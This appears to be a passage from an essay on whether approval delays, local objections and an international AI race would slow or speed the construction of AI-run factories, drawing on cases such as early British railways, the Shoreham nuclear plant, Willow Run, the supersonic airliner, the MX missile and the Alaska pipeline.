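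Courts already receive complaints that appear to be written with AI. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million American federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions. The share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.3% before ChatGPT's release to 16.9% afterward. But the total number of cases grew by only about 3%, and the study doesn't prove that AI caused the change. Judges dismissed 61% of the complaints that looked AI-written, compared with 54% of similar complaints that didn't.

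Courts have more extra work than the number of cases suggests. A study by Anand Shah and Joshua Levy, reported in 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*, found that cases without lawyers now include more motions for judges to consider. According to MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, the increase is clearest in simple disputes such as foreclosures, rather than complex ones such as patent suits. A challenge to a power plant's environmental review is closer in complexity to a patent suit, so the effect on construction may be small so far. But even unsuccessful lawsuits can cause delay, since they often take years.

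Planning offices are also affected. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Lewis Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases in which officials or reputable outside sources blamed AI for more numerous or more complex requests. The cases include comments on German environmental reviews, English local plans and Japan's national energy plan. They also include German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits. Some of these courts saw caseloads rise 55% in 2025 and largely blamed AI, and some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. TechRadar's *Everyone's got a free lawyer* reports that British public bodies are also struggling with AI-written complaints.

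Schmitz and colleagues nevertheless found the strain was moderate, and expect governments to be able to stop most floods. Governments can, for example, use AI to read the submissions. Cambridge City Council's *Harnessing the power of AI to transform planning consultations* (2025) describes a trial in which AI cut the time to process consultation responses from 18.5 hours to 16 minutes. Eichler's *AI tools aimed at modernising planning unveiled* (2026) reports that the British government introduced two more AI planning tools in June 2026. Such tools don't shorten comment periods or lawsuits, though.

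Governments can also make it harder to object, which is usually quicker than expanding their capacity. Japanese officials blocked submissions from certain internet addresses, and German and Japanese authorities dismissed consultation responses in batches. Australia considered reintroducing fees for freedom-of-information requests. Fees and in-person requirements deter poorer people most. A flood of objections could therefore lengthen approval delays at first and later give governments a reason to restrict the right to object.

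Hammond expects some regulators to lose control altogether. Companies would settle disputes through private AI arbitrators, and agencies could enforce only a small part of their rules. Construction might then speed up without any legislature voting to allow it.

### Railways and nuclear power

British landowners fought the early railways and then largely stopped. Each line needed an act of Parliament, where landowners were powerful. In 1825, landowners and canal companies helped defeat the bill for a railway between Liverpool and Manchester. Its promoters then moved the route away from some of the objectors' estates and sold a fifth of the shares to the Marquess of Stafford, who received the profits of a competing canal. A revised bill passed the next year. The House of Lords rejected a railway from London to Birmingham in 1832 but approved it in 1833, after the company agreed to pay far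 more for land. In 1846, Parliament passed more than 250 railway acts.

As railways became dominant, resistance to them faded partly because the companies offered people who could block them money, shares and more favorable routes. The success of the first lines made those offers more attractive. Poor tenants had much less influence, and railway construction forced tens of thousands of them out of their homes in London, usually without compensation.

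By contrast, resistance to nuclear power in the United States grew after the technology had spread. Nuclear plants' share of the country's electricity rose from about 1% in 1970 to 11% in 1980, but public opinion turned against new plants after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Local opposition could stop even a finished reactor, as it did at the Shoreham plant on Long Island. The utility announced the plant in the 1960s at an expected cost of about $75 million, and it eventually cost about $6 billion. After Three Mile Island, federal regulators required evacuation plans, for which utilities needed help from local governments. In 1983, Suffolk County concluded that nobody could evacuate the area safely and refused to take part, and the state's governor supported the county. Shoreham received its full operating license in 1989, but by then the utility had agreed to close it, and it never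 operated commercially.

Besides opposition, the industry faced slowing demand for electricity and high interest rates, and utilities had begun canceling reactors before the accident. But Suffolk County could still block the plant by withholding something the plant needed, even though the county had no authority over reactor design. In France, where the central government gave local opponents few ways to stop a project, nuclear power supplied about 70% of electricity by the late 1980s despite large protests.

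People can also depend on an industry and still refuse to live near it. Nearly all Americans used oil, but opposition to offshore drilling grew after a 1969 spill off Santa Barbara. Congress kept most of the Atlantic and Pacific coasts closed to new drilling from the early 1980s until 2008, while companies continued to drill in the Gulf of Mexico. Countries have also split over genetically modified crops, which now cover more than 90% of American corn and soybean fields. European farmers grow only one such crop commercially, mostly in Spain.

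Hammond prefers the example of ride-hailing. He writes that taxis' share of trips in markets such as New York fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years, despite often violent resistance. But ride-hailing companies could start with cars and phones that people already owned, and had millions of customers by the time cities wrote rules for them. A robot factory needs permission before it can operate and gain public support, so the railways are the closer comparison. These cases are too few to show how often resistance fades, but they suggest that the outcome doesn't depend only on an industry's growth.

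### When silence means consent

In the delay equation, a shorter approval delay speeds up growth by the same amount whether towns have welcomed the factories or lost the right to refuse them. A forecaster predicting only the pace of construction might not care which happened.

If a steelworks polluted the local water, residents who had agreed to it in return for payment could refuse its expansion, while residents who had lost their vote could only complain. Construction that depends on consent is therefore more likely to slow down again after an accident, as American nuclear construction did.

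While construction is speeding up, observers can still tell whether people are consenting to it or losing the power to stop it. If people are consenting, some towns should still refuse projects and have their refusals respected, and payments should rise as developers become richer. If people are losing power, refusals should stop having any effect, and payments may shrink. Drago and Laine suggest also checking whether government revenue starts to look more like an oil state's.

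People can also agree to every step and still end up without power. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, gives the example of the English aristocracy, which could see what was happening but mostly didn't share in a huge new source of wealth. Some aristocrats sold land to the railways at very good prices. Their families kept the money but lost most of their influence over the country during the following century.

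## Whether an AI race would remove the delays

A government might override its own residents' objections because it fears another state. If one country lets robots build factories while another spends years on hearings, the slower country could face a much larger arsenal, and its leaders might waive the rules to prevent that. Forecasters who expect fast growth often rely on this pressure to explain why permits wouldn't hold growth back for long.

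### The argument and its defenders

The argument has five premises:

1. Leaders believe that whoever has the most automated industry will dominate the rest.
2. Ordinary approval delays cost enough time to change who that is.
3. The state can lawfully waive its rules.
4. It will do so despite opposition at home.
5. Waiving the rules makes building faster.

In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the independent researcher Carl Shulman argues at length that an AI race would remove the delays. He expects some places to welcome construction. China and the Persian Gulf states already build cities very quickly, and a government would work hard to attract builders if doing so could multiply its people's income a hundredfold. If the United States refused and the United Arab Emirates accepted, he thinks Americans would see the results and want the same. But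 he considers military pressure the strongest force for removing delays.

Nuclear power seems to be a counterexample, since safety rules have made it uncompetitive in most countries. Shulman replies that those countries lost little by refusing it. France got cheap electricity from its reactors but couldn't supply the whole world with it, and no country lost the Cold War because it lacked civilian reactors. Nuclear weapons did affect the balance of power, and every great power either built them or relied on an ally that had. He expects an automated economy to have some of the strategic value of the weapons and far more economic value than the reactors.

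Binder similarly predicts that "someone would say yes." Even if the United States and China both refused, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the robots, and the temptation would never go away. Alexander's warning about "slow-motion national suicide" concerns the great powers themselves, as does the view of his co-author Kokotajlo. According to Rodriguez's summary, Kokotajlo believes that competition between the United States and China will override normal safety considerations.

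In their Forethought podcast, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian states might have a "structural advantage" in an industrial explosion. China's recent record makes this plausible. Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025) reports that China has entered the top ten of the Global Innovation Index and that its firms compete globally or dominate in electric vehicles, clean energy and drones. But Chinese officials sometimes give way to residents too. In 2016, protests led the city of Lianyungang to suspend work on a proposed nuclear fuel reprocessing plant. The city is also home to the Tianwan power station, where *AI 2027* puts China's first AI zone.

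Shulman's argument about havens rests on a different premise from Alexander's argument about great powers. It needs only one government somewhere to welcome the factories, which is very likely. But a small haven would take a while to matter. At Binder's doubling time of 1.2 years, a hundredfold increase in output takes about eight years, though foreign investment would shorten this. A haven would also need advanced chips, which American export controls already keep from several countries. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks even a small nation could outgrow the rest with a head start of years, if nobody attacked or blockaded it. A great power that disliked a haven's growth could therefore try to stop it instead of copying it.

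### Whether delay would change who leads

*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, asserts that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage". Industrial scale might be less decisive. In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, China could have the industrial lead and still have to respect the United States, which could threaten to retaliate with cheap and highly destructive weapons. But the race argument only requires leaders to believe that scale is decisive, and a leader who is unsure might still race rather than risk falling behind.

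The effect of delay on a country's lead is easier to estimate. Binder points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. But Chinese factories now produce roughly 1.7 times as much as American ones by value, so at a doubling time of 1.2 years the United States would have to start almost a year earlier just to match China's output. If the United States had the necessary AI two years before China, it would be producing about 1.9 times as much as China when China started, but a one-year approval delay would erase nearly all of that lead.

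Davidson and MacAskill also discuss why having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. Output has recently taken roughly 30 years to double. But a larger economy isn't necessarily more advanced. American GDP is about eight times Britain's, or three doublings, yet British technology isn't 90 years behind America's.

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson says a lead might not last because countries that are behind can copy technology that the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. He expects that even if the United States led in AI, most manufacturing would happen abroad, because most workers and factories are there. American AI might, for example, direct German workers in German plants. To keep its lead, the United States would have to stop its companies from making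 very profitable sales.

Approval delays in the United States would encourage this kind of spread. American AI companies could avoid the delays by working with foreign factories and still earn a great deal of money, but the factories would then be built in other countries. The delays therefore threaten a government that wants weapons much more than they threaten the companies' revenue.

### Willow Run

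The standard example of a democracy building quickly under threat is the Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan. The *Chronology* in Sarah Jo Peterson's *Planning the Home Front* (2013) gives these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 1941 | The Army Air Corps issues letters of intent for B-24 bombers |
| April 1941 | Ford breaks ground |
| September 1942 | The plant produces its first bomber |
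| August 1943 | The Army Air Forces confronts Ford over repeatedly missed schedules |
| March 1944 | Production peaks at one bomber every 63 minutes |

Ford broke ground only eight weeks after the letters, partly because Henry Ford already owned the land, according to Sherman and Shackman's *Willow Run's Glory Days*. Congress also didn't require environmental reviews until almost 30 years later. Willow Run therefore shows how fast a company can start building when the government has few rules to waive.

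Ford spent most of the three years getting the plant to work. The Washtenaw Voice (2021) puts the first bomber 14 months after groundbreaking, but Peterson's dates put it at nearly 17 months. The plant's net output for all of 1942 was 56 planes, most of which other companies assembled in Oklahoma and Texas. People called it "Willit Run?", and Senator Harry Truman's committee came to investigate. Each bomber had more than a million parts, and Ford needed over 30,000 metal dies to make them. The Army kept changing the bomber's design while Ford was still planning production.

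Workers also struggled to find housing, and by early 1942 there were no rooms to rent within 15 miles of the plant. That May, the federal housing agency announced 6,000 permanent homes, but in August the War Production Board cut the number to 2,500, and in October the government switched to temporary housing. The first dormitories opened in February 1943. Tropics of Meta's *The Motor City at War* (2013), a review of Peterson's book, explains that business leaders saw permanent public housing as a threat to the private market, while military leaders thought it would take resources from weapons. Congress had also required federal agencies to consult local officials about housing projects. Americans kept bargaining over housing for the plant's workers even during a total war.

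People might still staff the first factories of a takeoff, as they do in *AI 2027*, and unlike robots, they would need homes. A factory making robots in a desert zone could then face a housing shortage much like Willow Run's.

The politics before Pearl Harbor resemble an AI race more closely, because the United States was preparing for a conflict it hadn't yet joined. *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the official history, reports that aircraft procurement almost stopped in the summer of 1940. In June, the month France fell, Congress cut the profit limit on aircraft contracts from 12% to 8%, and manufacturers refused to sign. Seven weeks after Congress had provided $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had contracts for 33. Congress gave the companies better terms in early October, and the government eventually paid almost 90% of the cost of expanding and converting the industry.

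A frightened democracy changed its rules in a little over three months, which is the best historical support for the claim that governments would do the same for AI. However, the manufacturers were holding out for better terms, which Congress could provide, whereas many people who oppose data centers don't want them built at all.

### Two projects that opponents stopped

President Kennedy announced an American supersonic airliner in June 1963, about six months after Britain and France agreed to build Concorde. The Soviet Union's airliner flew in December 1968 and Concorde in March 1969, before Boeing had finished a prototype. President Nixon supported the American program as a way to keep the country's leadership in aviation. Opponents objected to sonic booms, airport noise, possible damage to the upper atmosphere and the cost to taxpayers. In March 1971, after the government had spent close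 to $1 billion, the House voted to stop funding the program, and the Senate then did the same by 51 votes to 46.

Congress did this while both rivals already had aircraft flying, so a visible foreign lead doesn't guarantee that a democracy will keep going. But the case is only loosely similar to an AI race. Jobs, exports and prestige were at stake, not national survival. Boeing also depended on public money, so Congress could end the program by withholding funds, whereas AI companies have private investors and a legislature would have to forbid them to build. Losing the race also turned out to do very little harm. Only 14 Concordes ever entered airline service, so the members of Congress who doubted that the race was worth winning were right.

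The MX missile is a closer match because the motive was military. By the late 1970s, American planners feared that accurate Soviet missiles could destroy American ones in their silos. In September 1979, President Carter approved a plan to move 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters in the deserts of Utah and Nevada, so that the Soviet Union wouldn't know which shelters to hit. Most of the land was federal, and few people lived there.

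Those few people objected strongly. Ranchers worried about water and grazing land, and the Western Shoshone claimed much of the area. In May 1981, the Mormon Church, the most influential institution in Utah, came out against the plan. Both states were conservative and generally supported the military. Senator Paul Laxalt of Nevada, one of President Reagan's closest friends, also opposed the plan. Reagan dropped it that October, although he had campaigned on rebuilding American forces.

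Opposition was only one reason. The plan was extremely expensive, and the Soviet Union could have built more warheads to hit every shelter. The government also had the alternative of using existing silos. The residents stopped the construction, but the government still put 50 missiles, fewer than planned, in silos in Wyoming starting in 1986.

The case is a reason to doubt that a desert zone for robot factories would be uncontroversial. But an AI zone would have more to offer its neighbors. A missile field would have made Utah and Nevada a target and brought few lasting jobs, while a robot factory could provide every resident with a large income.

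### What a government can waive, and what that speeds up

American presidents can't simply set the law aside in an emergency. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Congress, however, can change the law. A court order had held up the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline since April 1970. In November 1973, shortly after Arab states cut off oil supplies, Congress passed a law that declared the environmental review sufficient and barred most further lawsuits.

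Oil reached the end of the pipeline in the summer of 1977. The waiver ended a delay of more than three and a half years, but the companies then needed almost as long to build the pipeline, even though the steel pipe had been in Alaska since 1971. Waiving rules speeds up construction when a lawsuit or permit is holding it up, but it can't supply skilled workers or scarce equipment such as transformers.

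Defenders of the race argument can reasonably reply that AI-run factories could make more transformers and that the government could give important projects priority, as it did in wartime. Shulman adds that unlimited cheap AI lawyers would make paperwork easier. They would help with applications, but opponents could also use them to challenge the waiver. Equipment shortages are probably temporary, but they matter most at the start, when a race would be closest and a country would still have few robots to make what it lacks.

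### Talk of a race in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, the American government published an AI action plan titled "Winning the Race", which called for faster permits for data centers. The government has also used emergency powers to support energy projects.

Building times show little effect so far. Grid waits lengthened again in 2025, and most of the recent improvement in environmental reviews came earlier. Even the data centers that the federal government wants at its old uranium plants will take until the early 2030s. A plant that opened in 2025 had usually applied for its grid connection around 2020, so it will take several years to see whether projects that applied after the action plan move faster.

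Resistance has come from the president's party as well as the opposition. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although the ban's supporters had argued that differing state rules would help China. Josh Hawley, a Republican who criticizes data centers, is also one of the Senate's harshest critics of China. Greg Abbott, who ordered the Texas grid audit, is a Republican too. These politicians can accept that the country is in a race and still refuse to let their constituents pay for it.

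Describing AI development as a race may also protect policies that don't work. Davis (2026), in *Ten Lessons for Industrial Policy and One Chart*, argues that the political process is badly equipped to judge results against vague aims such as "beat China", so it is slow to recognize failures. A waiver that removed public hearings without speeding up construction could therefore last for years.

Still, recent politics may be a poor guide to politics during a takeoff. Shulman observed in the 80,000 Hours interview that AI had not yet meaningfully changed the balance of power. In 2026, voters and governors were mostly concerned with power bills and water, and no rival's arsenal was doubling every year. A politician who opposes a data center under those conditions might support a robot factory if a rival were arming that fast.

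### Whether leaders would notice in time

*Summary of Situational Awareness* reports Aschenbrenner's prediction that both governments will probably "wake up" within a few years and devote massive resources to winning. The export control order on Anthropic's models supports part of this prediction, because officials acted within days. But they didn't waive any rules for factories, and noticing that AI can hack computers is different from noticing that a rival's industry has begun to double every year.

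Under the fastest forecasts, politicians would have very little time to act. Shulman compares economic growth at full speed to fitting the Industrial Revolution into a single election cycle. Legislators would have as much trouble passing a waiver in that time as voters would have stopping one.

Of the two equal economies compared earlier, with approval delays of half a year and four and a half years, the one with the shorter delay becomes twice as large as the other after about two years. If the slower country's leaders only notice the gap then, and need another year and a half to change the law and open the first factories under it, their rival will be more than three times as large by the time those factories open.

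But a late waiver could recover much of this. By then the slower country would have about four years' worth of projects waiting for approval. If companies had already bought the materials and could finish everything at once, those projects would nearly triple its industry and reduce the rival's advantage to about 20%. The Alaska pipeline suggests that finishing would take much longer. If companies had bought nothing while they waited, there would be no sudden recovery. A country that expected to eventually waive its rules could prepare by stockpiling machinery, but approving some sites in advance would be simpler.

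### Whether rivals could agree to slow down

A race can also end by agreement. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman, suggested that people whose incomes had already multiplied might prefer a slower and safer transition, and that better monitoring technology could make an agreement possible. Shulman accepts that countries might settle for doubling the economy every year instead of every month. He thinks an agreement between the great powers to limit military advantage could bring a significant slowdown. But each country's fear for its safety is also a reason to go faster unless the others slow down too.

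Binder objects that a third country could break any such agreement. This is less of a problem while only a few countries can make advanced chips, because the United States and China could cut off a country that refused to cooperate. Such a breach would be harder to prevent once chip factories had spread.

Researchers have begun to consider what could make the United States and China keep a bargain. Plan A relies on monitored zones and a shared cap on robots. In *Buying Into the Singularity*, a podcast hosted by Nevin Freeman, two members of the AI Futures Project discuss "mutually assured compute destruction" and why American data centers end up in Mongolia under the plan. Presumably China could destroy them there if the United States cheated. Forethought's *ForeWord* of November 2026 introduces a discussion of whether an American lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead in industry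 on Earth, and how that might affect a bargain. Each side would then have something the other feared, which usually makes a deal easier. An agreement would leave room for permits, though probably more for caps and inspections than for town hearings.

### The weakest premise

The weakest part of the race argument is the assumption that democratic governments will waive their rules despite opposition at home. Congress clearly has the power to do so, and waivers can save years when permission is the main obstacle. But opponents of the supersonic airliner and the MX shelters won even though the rival's aircraft and missiles already existed, and the MX opponents were few and lived in a desert. Aircraft companies quickly got what they wanted in 1940, but a war was under way in Europe and their demands were much easier to meet.

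This weakness matters less for states whose residents can't vote officials out. A race might therefore first affect where factories are built, since China or a Gulf state could start building while American counties were still holding hearings. That construction would give American leaders the evidence they now lack. Whether they then acted in three months, as Congress did in 1940, would depend on how many of the remaining opponents could be paid to drop their objections.
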